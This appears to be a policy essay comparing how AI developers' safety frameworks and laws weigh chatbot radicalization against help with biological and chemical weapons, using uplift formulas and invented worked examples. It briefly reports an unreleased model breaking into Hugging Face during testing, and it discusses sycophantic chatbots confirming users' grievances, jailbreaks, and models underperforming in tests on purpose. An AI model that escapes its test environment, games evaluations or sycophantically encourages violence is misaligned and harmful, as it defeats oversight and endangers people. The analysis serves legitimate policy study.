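# Should AI Misuse Evaluations Weigh Radicalization as Heavily as Weapons Uplift?

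## What misuse evaluations measure and how two risks can be compared

A misuse evaluation tests whether an AI model could help people cause serious harm, and whether it would. AI developers run these tests before they release a new model, and government institutes and outside contractors run them too. The most consequential tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, where a bad result can delay a release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the large developers' industry body, lists CBRN first among the domains on which the companies largely agree, before cyberattacks and models that act on their own.

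Radicalization, the process by which a person comes to support or commit violence for an ideological cause, is not on that list. Yet chatbots hold long private conversations with people about whatever they bring up. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a crossbow after he had discussed his plan to kill the Queen with a chatbot "girlfriend". *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, a 2026 article in *CTC Sentinel*, notes that counterterrorism analysts have pointed to the case ever since. Developers test far less for this kind of influence than for weapons help. Whether that balance is right depends on how much harm each risk adds and what more testing could do about it.

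### What a model can do and what it will do

The simplest misuse evaluation resembles an exam. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) describes how Google assessed the CBRN risk of two Gemini systems by asking domain experts to judge the answers to 50 adversarial questions. In red teaming, testers play the attacker and try to coax forbidden material out of the model. Alice, a trust and safety company, did this with several flagship models in February 2026. Its testers imitated a lone individual and used only conversation and persuasion, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. In a larger evaluation, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran more than 20,000 trials on 14 models to test how much they help with fraud. It scored each response on how far a criminal could act on it and on whether it gathered information better than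 a basic web search. It found that 88.5% of responses scored low on the first measure and 67.5% on the second.

A model may score low on a misuse evaluation because it lacks the information or because it refuses to share it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) separates these causes by defining two versions of the same system. The "pre-mitigation" version is trained only to be helpful and answers every request, so testing it shows what the model can do. The "post-mitigation" version has all the safeguards, so testing it shows how the model will respond to members of the public.

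Testers do not always make this distinction. *AI and Biological Risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum review of tests, notes with regret that OpenAI's red-teaming of GPT-5 for violent attack planning appeared to test the model's safety training rather than its capabilities. A good result on such a test is useful, but it does not show how much the model could help someone who found a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusals.

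A persuasion evaluation can measure whether a model tries to persuade someone or whether it succeeds. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) describes a test in which researchers instruct a model to persuade a user of a harmful statement, for example that the user should join ISIS, and record whether the model tries. Whether the attempt would work on a real person is much harder to study, because no ethics board would let researchers try to recruit participants to a terrorist group.

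### Uplift and its baseline

A model that can and does help with a harmful task may still add little, because much dangerous information is already in libraries and on the web. The quantity of interest is therefore uplift, which is how much better a person does at the task with the model than with existing tools such as a search engine. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares the path to harm to a ladder that each actor has already partly built. Evaluators should ask which missing rungs the model supplies and how many the actor would still lack.

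Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an experiment with at least three groups. People in one group work on the task with ordinary tools, a second group has the AI working alone, and in the third people work with the AI. The uplift ratio is the score of people with AI divided by the score of people without it:

U = (human with AI) / (human alone)

If 4 people in 100 complete a stand-in laboratory task with a search engine and 20 in 100 complete it with the model, U is 5. The paper gives an effect of this size as an example of what a study should be able to detect. The AI-alone group is there to show whether people contributed anything or merely passed on a finished answer. If nobody completes the task without the model, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a reason for the closest scrutiny.

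A ratio alone is a poor guide to harm, because going from one success in a million to five in a million also gives U = 5. Clymer and colleagues therefore define uplift as a difference in risk, calculated as expected damage with the safeguarded assistant deployed minus expected damage with no assistant.

Both definitions need a baseline. A pre-AI baseline is the technology available at a fixed date, while a post-AI baseline is whatever is already available, including rival models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds that they don't consistently specify which baseline they use. In mid-2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model, while Meta asked whether a model enabled outcomes that were "net new" even compared with other frontier models.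 If ten successive models each raised the risk by 5% over the last, each increase would look minor against a post-AI baseline, even though the risk would have risen by 63% from the fixed baseline.

Neither baseline fits radicalization very well. The fair comparison for a chatbot that befriends somebody is the forum, video channel or human recruiter that the same person would otherwise have found, not a search engine. A deeper problem with the experiments is that researchers give participants a task and measure how well they carry it out. Because the task fixes everyone's goal in advance, an uplift study of this design would not detect whether a model changed people's goals.

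### Three ways into a violent act

A model can shape a person's motive, help an already motivated person plan a conventional attack, or help build a weapon capable of mass casualties. Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the UK government, makes nearly the same distinctions in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025). His seven possible terrorist harms from generative AI include "chatbot radicalisation", "attack facilitation" and "attack innovation".

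Radicalization can mean coming to approve of violence (radicalization of opinion) or coming to commit it (radicalization of action). Far more people approve of violence than commit it, so a test that detects a shift in opinion does not show that an attack will follow. The worry about chatbots centers on sustained, private exchanges in which a grievance can harden because no other person is there to object. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) calls these closed-loop conversations. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users to keep their approval, would make the problem worse.

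This route may involve no misuse at all. Most research on AI and extremism has dealt with extremists who exploit a tool, but Dukić and colleagues examine how the chatbot itself may shape the risk, including for users who have only just encountered an extremist idea. Somebody who opens a companion app out of loneliness and starts to complain about migrants has asked for nothing forbidden. British terrorism law, as Hall reads it, does not cover such a conversation, however incendiary it becomes, unless it amounts to preparing an attack or leaves the user in possession of instructional material. Safeguards that look for dangerous requests can also miss the conversation, because it may contain none.

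Radicalization through chatbots may not matter much. According to *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, becoming a terrorist is a messy, social process that technology rarely causes by itself, and research has yet to show how a machine could automate it. This objection is stronger against the idea that chatbots could radicalize people en masse than against the idea that they could radicalize a few of their very many users, and terrorism usually needs only a few people.

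Attack planning assistance is help with targets, timing or conventional weapons for someone who already means to attack. *AI and Bomb Plots*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes two ways a model could help a plotter. It could make them more skilled, and it could make them harder to catch, either by advising them on avoiding surveillance or by removing the need to contact other people. Police foil a large fraction of bomb plots, so the second effect could matter a good deal, and GovAI thinks current evaluations may neglect it.

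Sources disagree about how many more people would die. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) describes a scenario in which bombings like the one at the Boston Marathon (5 dead by its count) become as effective as the one in Oklahoma City (168), and shootings like San Bernardino (14) become as complex as the Paris attacks (130). The comparison probably overstates what the technology can do, because the Paris attackers were a team backed by an organization, and a chatbot does not supply accomplices. Hall expects incremental gains, greater for lone attackers than for groups.

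Help with mass-casualty weapons (weapons uplift) differs from planning help because the technical work has kept nearly everyone from acquiring such weapons. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) lists the barriers to an attack with an engineered virus: identifying a suitable pathogen, making it in a laboratory, and carrying out the operation without being stopped. A model that coached a novice past all of them would enable one person to do harm on a much larger scale.

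### What "weight" can mean

Giving two risks equal weight in an evaluation could mean any of several decisions, and an argument that supports one may not support another.

Equal weight could mean a release threshold, a capability level at which a developer has committed to add safeguards or hold a model back. In the scheme that the Frontier Model Forum describes, a model that crosses the capability threshold is assessed more closely. A second threshold, for residual risk (the risk that remains with safeguards in place), determines whether the model can be released. A rule like this needs a capability that testers can measure before release and connect to a severe outcome.

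Weight could mean a share of the testing budget, including money, staff and the time of the few experts on the subject. The risks compete directly for these resources. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* points out that every pound or hour spent on countering AI-enabled terrorism is lost to other counterterrorism work. The usual principle is to allocate resources by likelihood and impact, but that leaves out how much evaluators can learn from a test. A large risk with a cheap, reliable test may need less of the budget than a smaller one that nobody yet knows how to measure.

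Weighing a risk heavily can also mean applying stricter safeguards. The model may refuse more readily, an automatic classifier may screen each message, and the developer may ban accounts or call the police sooner. A developer can tighten all of these without setting a release threshold. Much of the burden falls on users, including historians, journalists and people who want to be talked out of an idea.

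The last consideration is legal duty. Dukić and colleagues want the UK government to bring standalone chatbots under online safety law and providers to run multi-turn tests, which score a whole conversation rather than a single reply. Hall is more hesitant, suggesting that an offense of making software specifically designed to stir up hatred be considered but seeing little evidence of an existing problem that requires new law.

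### A common formula

Comparing the risks requires a common unit, and the plainest one is expected deaths per year. Expected harm is the probability of each outcome times its severity, added up over the outcomes. For deliberate killing it breaks into four factors:

expected deaths per year = N × a × s × D

| Factor | Meaning | How a model could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| N | People who intend to kill | Radicalization brings more people to that intention |
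| a | Share of them who attempt an attack in a given year | Radicalization turns intention into action |
| s | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Planning help and weapons uplift add skill and reduce the chance of arrest |
| D | Deaths per successful attack | Weapons uplift makes far deadlier methods available; planning help can make conventional attacks worse |

AI's contribution is the difference between the total with the model (subscript 1) and the total without it (subscript 0):

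AI's contribution = (N₁ × a₁ × s₁ × D₁) − (N₀ × a₀ × s₀ × D₀)

Similar formulas appear in the literature. For example, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success, estimating each first without AI and then with it. Counting attempts per actor suits computer crime, where the same gang strikes repeatedly, but the share of actors who make an attempt is a better measure for lone killers, who seldom get a second try.

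The factors in the table can apply to both risks. Murray and colleagues tell their experts to consider that AI may attract less sophisticated actors who would otherwise not have been involved. Righetti's model of lone attackers with engineered viruses includes a similar effect. In that model, AI mainly raises the share of people able to make a virus, but it also doubles the share of non-specialists who would try. The model's totals, which include both changes, are about 2,000 expected deaths a year at baseline and 14,000 if future systems pass certain capability levels without further safeguards.

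Because the factors multiply, the two risks amplify each other. Take an invented country in which 1,000 people intend to kill, 1% of them make an attempt each year, a tenth of attempts succeed and each success kills five. That makes ten attempts, one success and 5 expected deaths a year. Now let chatbots raise N by 10% and s by 50%. There are 11 attempts, 15% of them succeed, and the expected toll is 8.25. The rise is 65%, where adding the two effects would have given 60%:

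1.10 × 1.50 = 1.65

The extra five points are deaths caused by people whom models both moved to violence and helped to succeed. Two teams that separately studied radicalization and help with weapons and planning would both miss these deaths. The interaction also changes how many deaths a safeguard prevents. Preventing the rise in N saves half a death a year if s has not changed, but three quarters if s has already risen. An increase in either risk therefore strengthens the case for work on the other.

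The same figures give the attributable fraction, the share of a harm that would not have happened without a given cause. Here it is 3.25 out of 8.25, or 39%. That share is very hard to establish in a real case. Finding a chatbot on an attacker's phone shows that the attacker used one, but does not show that the attack depended on it.

Simple multiplication treats everyone in N as average, but people whom a chatbot has newly drawn in may be younger, lonelier and less competent than those who were already committed. If the newcomers in the invented country succeed half as often as the rest, the total rises by 57.5%, less than the sum of the two separate effects. A careful analyst estimates each group separately and adds up the results, as Righetti does for biology PhDs, science graduates and everyone else. Conventional and mass-casualty attacks need separate calculations for the same reason.

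Some published models cannot capture AI's effect on radicalization. Clymer and colleagues assume that the number of attempts per year is fixed and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, and a fixed number of attempts is a reasonable simplification for their purpose, a safety case about novices seeking technical help. But it keeps the product N × a fixed. Anyone who treats a low risk estimate from such a model as evidence about AI and terrorism in general is therefore assuming that AI has no effect on radicalization.

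D is hard to estimate for a different reason when its distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very rare events account for most of the expected total. A weapon that kills a million people once in a thousand years, on average, has the same expected toll as a run of attacks that kills a thousand people every year. But there is about a 99% chance that the records for any given decade would include no deaths from the weapon, while they would include deaths from the smaller attacks every year. Past casualty figures are therefore a much better basis for estimating the harm from knives, guns and bombs than from pandemics.

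### What a count of deaths leaves out

The main argument for measuring harm in deaths is that they can be counted, but they are only part of the harm terrorism does. An attack that wounds forty people and kills nobody scores zero on the formula. Hall lists bereavement, trauma, survivor's guilt and lost prospects among the consequences for individuals, and adds that terrorist violence is partly symbolic and meant to frighten far more people than its victims.

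Political damage is even harder to include in a comparison. Threats to members of parliament can influence a legislature's decisions even if no one is attacked. Hall also describes a slower "social degradation", in which AI-made falsehoods about a government or a minority feed hostility and perhaps, eventually, violence. He suspects that generative AI may have its greatest effect here, though the link to any particular attack is too indirect for terrorism law. Official definitions of catastrophe already cover more than deaths. The Frontier Model Forum cites the UK's National Risk Register, which counts tens of billions of pounds of economic damage as catastrophic alongside more than 1,000 deaths, and the US emergency agency FEMA, whose definition includes harm to national morale and to the functioning of government.

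These omissions probably understate the harm from radicalization more than the harm from weapons uplift. Most people who take up an extremist cause never kill anyone, but some harass, threaten or assault people, and hate crimes of that kind hardly appear in a death count. An epidemic also causes large uncounted harms, including illness, closed schools and lost work, but these tend to rise with the number of deaths, so a death count partly reflects them. It can miss the harm from a campaign of intimidation entirely, because such a campaign can do damage without killing anyone.

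## What companies and laws require to be tested now

The largest AI developers set out their release thresholds in documents called frontier safety frameworks. The 2026 frameworks of OpenAI, Google and Meta all cover help with biological and chemical weapons. None of the three names radicalization, although Google has a threshold for manipulation that might cover part of it. The companies write these documents and can change them, but laws in California and the European Union now have some influence on what they contain.

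### Which risks can delay a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets release thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level for weapons if it meaningfully helps novices create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could have done with 2021 tools. OpenAI may release such a model only with safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk. The "Critical" level covers a model that could help an expert create a dangerous new pathogen, or that could do all the laboratory work without a person. OpenAI has committed to halting development of such a model until it has worked out adequate safeguards. OpenAI runs the tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses.

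OpenAI's Astra model shows what a threshold does in practice. In August 2026, the company concluded that the unreleased model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training, put its largest training run on hold and required constant monitoring of its most capable models in training. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, and the company released Astra two days later with stronger protections. The threshold made OpenAI spend heavily and wait, though it did not prevent the release. The framework would not have required a similar response to evidence that Astra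 was drawing people toward violence.

The list of thresholds may soon change. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer fits the systems the company builds. OpenAI posted no new version on its *Safety* news page between October 7 and November 9.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct a system or shut it down. Some of its tests have a pass mark. Under one illustrative rule, a model that has crossed the weapons threshold must respond safely to at least 80% of the questions in a test about biological weapons, and to at least 40% when testers use a typical set of jailbreaks. Under the 2025 version, Meta would have stopped developing a model at the top risk level and would not have released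 one at the next level down. The 2026 version allows both if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. When a model crosses one of the first three, which cover misuse, an internal body must judge the remaining risk acceptable before release. It uses a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards are good enough, to help it decide. The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied their thresholds to CBRN weapons and automated AI research. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it did not yet understand highly persuasive models well enough to make commitments about them.

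Companies do not treat all CBRN weapons alike. OpenAI removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its thresholds in 2025, although a nuclear attack could kill many thousands of people. It reasoned that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, which makes the risk hard to study, and that a plotter would still need fissile material. Meta also has no nuclear threshold, because it sees access to materials as the main bottleneck. A very grave risk can therefore have no threshold, either because the company cannot measure it or because something other than the model limits it. Giving radicalization equal weight because of its severity alone would mean using a rule that these companies do not apply even to nuclear weapons.

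### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI once had a threshold for persuasion too. Its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, along with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and model autonomy. OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025), so a high rating for persuasion alone could have blocked a release. In August 2024 the company rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion and kept it available.

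That threshold would probably have been a poor detector of radicalization. Its critical level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. A model that had hardly any effect on most people would fall far short of this, but could still influence the few users who were already isolated, angry and looking for a cause.

OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. Under the revised framework, it tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

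- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those actors using the tools of 2021.
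- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can prevent it once the process has begun.

The company concluded that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", citing in particular its definition of severe harm. It said it sets a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. It said it would handle persuasion in other ways, such as investigating covert influence campaigns and prohibiting the use of its products to manipulate political views.

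Radicalization fits several of these criteria poorly, but not all. The causal path is plausible, but ethical limits on experiments make measurement difficult. Novelty is debatable because forums and human recruiters radicalized people long before chatbots, though no recruiter could hold private conversations with millions of people at once. The process is slow enough for a friend, a doctor or the police to interrupt it, although any deaths that result are irreversible.

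Severity is less clear-cut than OpenAI's explanation suggests. Its definition requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, but they need not happen in a single event, so small attacks could reach that total over enough years. Whether chatbots could cause that many is an empirical question, and OpenAI gave no estimate when it explained the removal.

OpenAI could also have made persuasion one of the "research categories" that its 2025 framework created for risks that do not yet meet the criteria but need more study. It did this for nuclear weapons and for a model's ability to underperform deliberately in tests, but not for persuasion. OpenAI argued that many of the challenges persuasion poses need solutions at a "systemic or societal level", and gave the example of work on standards and state laws for showing where digital content comes from. Such labels could help against faked videos and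 propaganda, but they would do little for someone in a private conversation who already knows that he is talking to a machine.

A year later, OpenAI covered persuasion again under the name "harmful manipulation". OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it complies with new laws, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The new document defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behavior, including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. It divides cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control into three risk tiers each but sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, and OpenAI calls its approach exploratory.

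OpenAI explains the difference by saying that monitoring after release may protect against manipulation better than testing before it. Monitoring can track how real users, including vulnerable ones, behave over months, which a laboratory test cannot reproduce. But it finds a problem only after people have been exposed to it, which is too late to delay the release. A monitoring system that searches for coordinated campaigns could also easily overlook one user whose conversations are becoming more violent.

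### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

Of the thresholds in these frameworks, Google's comes closest to covering radicalization. A model reaches it if its conversations can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in specific high-stakes situations, and if additional harm at a severe scale would reasonably follow. Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. It calls the research "nascent" and the threshold exploratory.

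Whether radicalization would count depends on how it happens. If an extremist group built a recruiting bot on a Google model, and the bot reliably turned sympathizers into attackers, that would be misuse in Google's sense, because a hostile group would be exploiting the model to cause harm. The effect would be systematic, and with enough recruits the harm might well be severe.

The case of a lonely user whose companion app encourages his hatred is a much worse fit. Nobody set out to misuse the model, at least at first. The change in beliefs is also hard to call systematic if it happens to one user in several million.

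Google's definition refers to expected harm, so in principle the company could add up a tiny risk over a very large number of users. If a model with 500 million users moved one in 50 million of them to carry out an attack each year, and each attack killed eight people, there would be ten attacks and 80 deaths a year. The framework gives no figure for "severe", so Google would have to decide whether 80 deaths spread over ten attacks counted as severe.

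Google also has a lower threshold for CBRN weapons, which applies when a model creates a material risk of attacks that cause "significant but not severe harm". A chemical attack that killed 80 people might fall under it. Manipulation has no such lower threshold. For radicalization, this absence matters more than the wording of the main threshold, because radicalization is likely to cause harm that is significant but not severe. Google says it may add lower thresholds for other risks as its analysis develops.

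Google also says it does not require very costly protection against theft of a highly manipulative model because the harm would develop more slowly and society has defenses against large-scale misuse. Both points are more convincing for a public propaganda campaign, which journalists and rival politicians can see and answer, than for private conversations.

By contrast, Meta's framework in principle leaves harms that unfold gradually, or that people can partly remedy, to the company's other safety processes. Yet one of its cyber thresholds covers a kind of slow, personal manipulation, namely scams in which an AI system selects victims, wins their trust in long conversations and takes their money. No single victim's loss would be catastrophic, but the threshold concerns the large-scale casualties or financial losses that automated fraud could cause in total.

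The comparison is limited because a scam has a criminal operator and losses that are easy to express in dollars, while a radicalizing conversation may have no operator and usually leads to no attack. Still, the comparison weakens the claim that harm through one-to-one persuasion is the wrong kind of harm for a release threshold.

### What system cards test

Violent extremism appears more often in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. A card includes results on the threshold capabilities and shows how well the model avoids responses that company policy forbids. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 included extremism as a category of disallowed content, along with threatening hate speech and instructions for self-harm. Anthropic's cards from the same year also treated violent extremism as one of several restricted topics.

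OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how such a test works. OpenAI chooses conversations that resemble difficult cases from real use and that existing models did not yet handle ideally, then measures the share of responses that stay within its policies. It tests the model without the classifiers and other protections that surround it in the finished product. Across all these safety tests, OpenAI found that Astra did as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, or better. Because the examples are deliberately hard, the scores do not show how often an ordinary user gets a harmful answer. OpenAI also changes the tests over time and warns against comparing scores from different cards.

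A separate group of tests is more relevant to radicalization. They use conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent becomes clear only from the whole exchange, and the model has to notice it and calm the situation. OpenAI reports significant gains on every set but does not say how many turns the conversations had, so the result is hard to interpret. A model that can handle twenty messages may not handle six months of daily companionship. OpenAI also tested the model together with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, which is a sensible step toward covering longer periods.

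Other tests measure whether a model will help plan attacks. In one, automated attackers try to jailbreak the model on biological weapons, violence and cyberattacks. In another, the attackers adapt over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no dangerous help in any of a set number of attempts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra, when working as an agent that can take actions, acts more safely than Sol if a user asks for help planning a violent attack.

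These tests begin with a user who already wants to do harm or shows signs of it. They measure whether the model would help a dangerous person or calm him down, not whether it could make a harmless person dangerous. A sycophantic model might do most of its damage earlier, by repeatedly confirming a grievance before the user has mentioned violence. The closest test in the Astra card measures emotional reliance. OpenAI's rule is that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age, and the card reports better scores than Sol's for users under 18. Such a test could detect a chatbot that cuts a teenager off from other people, but not one that agrees with his political views.

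A bad score on extremism would not necessarily stop a release. OpenAI says that it uses these tests to ensure that the model's behavior "meets our safety bar", and it can hold a model back for any reason. But the Preparedness Framework does not commit OpenAI to act on the scores. If a new model did worse on extremism than the last one, OpenAI could explain the result in the card and release the model anyway. Something similar happened on a small scale with Astra, which scored slightly worse than Sol on hateful requests that combined text and images. OpenAI noted that the difference was not statistically significant, so releasing the model was reasonable, but the card does not state how large a decline would have required OpenAI to act.

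Developers can make behavioral tests binding. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within the limits people set for it, and required Astra to pass them before employees could use it widely. These tests cover what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. OpenAI could similarly set a pass mark for conversations about violence, but it would first need a test it trusted.

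### One shooting under three sets of rules

A concrete case makes the legal definitions easier to compare. Suppose a man talks to a chatbot for months about a minority he blames for his problems. The chatbot agrees with him and praises his courage when he starts talking about killing. It never helps him with weapons or targets. He buys a rifle and kills eight people.

California's SB 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This threshold is much lower than the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's own definition, but a shooting that kills eight people still falls far below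 it. Seven such shootings would kill 56 people and still not count, because the threshold applies to each incident separately.

A larger shooting probably wouldn't be covered either. SB 53 covers only certain kinds of conduct by a model: expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, and escape from human control. The clause on serious crime reads more naturally as a description of AI systems that do the harm themselves, though a lawyer could argue that it includes the chatbot's conduct, since a person who knowingly urged a killer on might be guilty of murder. Coverage therefore depends on what the model does as well as on the death toll. If the chatbot had given expert help with a nerve agent that could foreseeably kill 60 people, the law would clearly cover the risk.

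Eight deaths would also fall below the threshold in New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The bill that the state legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

The European Union's rules come closer to covering the case. Developers can follow its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code names four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It defines manipulation as strategically distorting people's behavior or beliefs by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The killer was a single user who made no such decisions, and nobody had a strategy for influencing him. The definition would fit better if the same chatbot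 were encouraging thousands of users in a similar way. The Code also asks developers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to public safety. A developer could include radicalization among them, but no rule explicitly requires this.

The AI Act may still apply after the shooting. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents, including those in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a person's death. An investigator would have to connect the death to the chatbot. A developer might therefore have to report a shooting even though no rule had required it to test for that danger beforehand. OpenAI lists a serious incident among the events that could make it revise its published assessment of a model's risks.

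### Public oversight outside the thresholds

Governments also regulate online harm and test models without using release thresholds. The UK's AI Security Institute studies misuse far less harmful than a mass-casualty attack, such as the fraud covered by the tests described earlier, but it has no legal power to block a model. It can report a problem to a developer or a minister, who then decides what to do about it.

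Britain's Online Safety Act can impose penalties, but as passed in 2023 it mainly regulates search engines and services on which users encounter one another's posts. A social network has to assess the risk that its users will see terrorist content and take steps to reduce it. A standalone chatbot that neither searches the web nor shows users one another's material can fall outside those duties, even if it produces similar content. Hall reads terrorism law as leaving this gap open, and Dukić and colleagues want the government to close it.

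The table sets out who measures what, what follows from a bad result, and whether the invented shooting would count.

| Company or rule | What it covers | Consequence of a bad result | The invented shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Capability in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release; at the Critical level, a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate ones | Outside |
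| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Adds harmful manipulation, chiefly through monitoring after release | No risk tiers for manipulation | Probably outside |
| OpenAI, Astra system card | Safe responses in difficult conversations, including ones about violence | Published score, with no commitment to delay release | Tests cover some of the chatbot's replies, but not its effect on the user |
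| Google | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research | Release only if an internal body accepts the residual risk | Probably outside, unless someone used the model to recruit attackers |
| Meta | Cyberattacks, including mass fraud; chemical and biological weapons; loss of control | Release only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower | Outside |
| Anthropic, 2024 and 2025 policies | CBRN weapons and automated AI research | Stronger safeguards before release | Outside |
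| California, SB 53 | Listed causes of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Duty to publish a framework and follow it | Outside |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar catastrophic harms | Similar duties from January 2027 | Outside |
| EU Code of Practice and AI Act | Four named systemic risks, and others that a developer identifies | Developer must judge the risk acceptable before release; must report serious incidents | Probably outside the named risks; possibly a reportable incident |
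| UK, Online Safety Act as passed in 2023 | Illegal content on search engines and services where users share material | Regulator can fine the service | Outside if the chatbot stands alone |

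## Estimating the harm from help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic treat persuasion differently, but all four have set thresholds for biological weapons. The worst biological attack could kill more people than decades of shootings and bombings, and nobody could undo it once it had begun. Very few people know how to carry one out, and chatbots matter here because they can supply that expertise.

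### Why expertise is the bottleneck

A mass-casualty attack requires somebody who is both willing and able to commit it. Suppose that one person in a million would kill thousands of strangers if it were easy, and that one in 100,000 has the skill to make a weapon that could do it. A world of 8 billion people would then contain 8,000 willing people and 80,000 capable ones. If skill and willingness are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.08. If a model brings the skill within reach of one person in 1,000, that number rises to eight.

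These figures are invented, and a real increase would probably be smaller, since a tutor does not provide a laboratory, money or patience. A hundredfold rise in willingness would have the same effect as one in skill, but is much harder to imagine.

Attacks with guns, knives and vehicles are limited mainly by motive rather than skill. Hundreds of millions of people could kill someone tomorrow with something they already own, but almost none of them want to. Extra motive therefore matters most for weapons this easy to get, and extra skill for those that hardly anyone can make.

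Biological weapons dominate the estimate because some can spread from person to person. A chemical or radiological weapon harms people exposed to the material, so the toll depends on how much the attacker can make and disperse. A nuclear weapon could kill hundreds of thousands of people, but it needs fissile material, which a chatbot cannot provide. A contagious disease can keep spreading after the attack. If 100 people catch it and each patient infects two more, the tenth round of infection produces over 100,000 new cases. Covid-19 has killed at least 7 million people, and estimates based on excess deaths are several times higher.

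That growth also gives the harm a heavy tail, but only for diseases that pass easily between people. Anthrax and biological toxins do not spread this way, and their effects are closer to those of a chemical weapon. Epidemics also slow down as people change their behavior and doctors learn to treat the disease.

### The record of attacks

Attackers outside governments have rarely used these weapons and have killed few people with them. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in an Oregon town with salmonella, hoping to keep voters at home during a county election. The attack made 751 people ill and killed nobody. In March 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people by the usual count and injuring thousands. In 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five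 people died and 17 others fell ill.

The three attacks killed 18 people in all. The truck bomb in Oklahoma City, a month after the Tokyo attack, killed 168.

Aum is the strongest evidence that lack of expertise is not the only obstacle. The cult had a large fortune, university-trained scientists and several years to work. It killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto before it attacked Tokyo, but its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin killed no one. A good chatbot might have corrected some of the cult's technical mistakes, but it would not have made the cult better organized or less prone to rush an attack when the police were closing in.

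The other two cases are weaker evidence of what a determined killer could achieve. The Rajneeshees wanted to make voters ill, not to kill them. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. If that is right, the attacker already had more skill than any novice could learn from a chatbot, and the method he chose killed five people.

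The small number of deaths does not show that the risk is negligible. No terrorist has killed 100,000 people with a disease in the 42 years since the Oregon attack, but at the usual 95% confidence level, that record is consistent with a yearly probability of such an attack of up to about 7%. The record therefore rules out very high estimates, and choosing among the lower ones requires other evidence.

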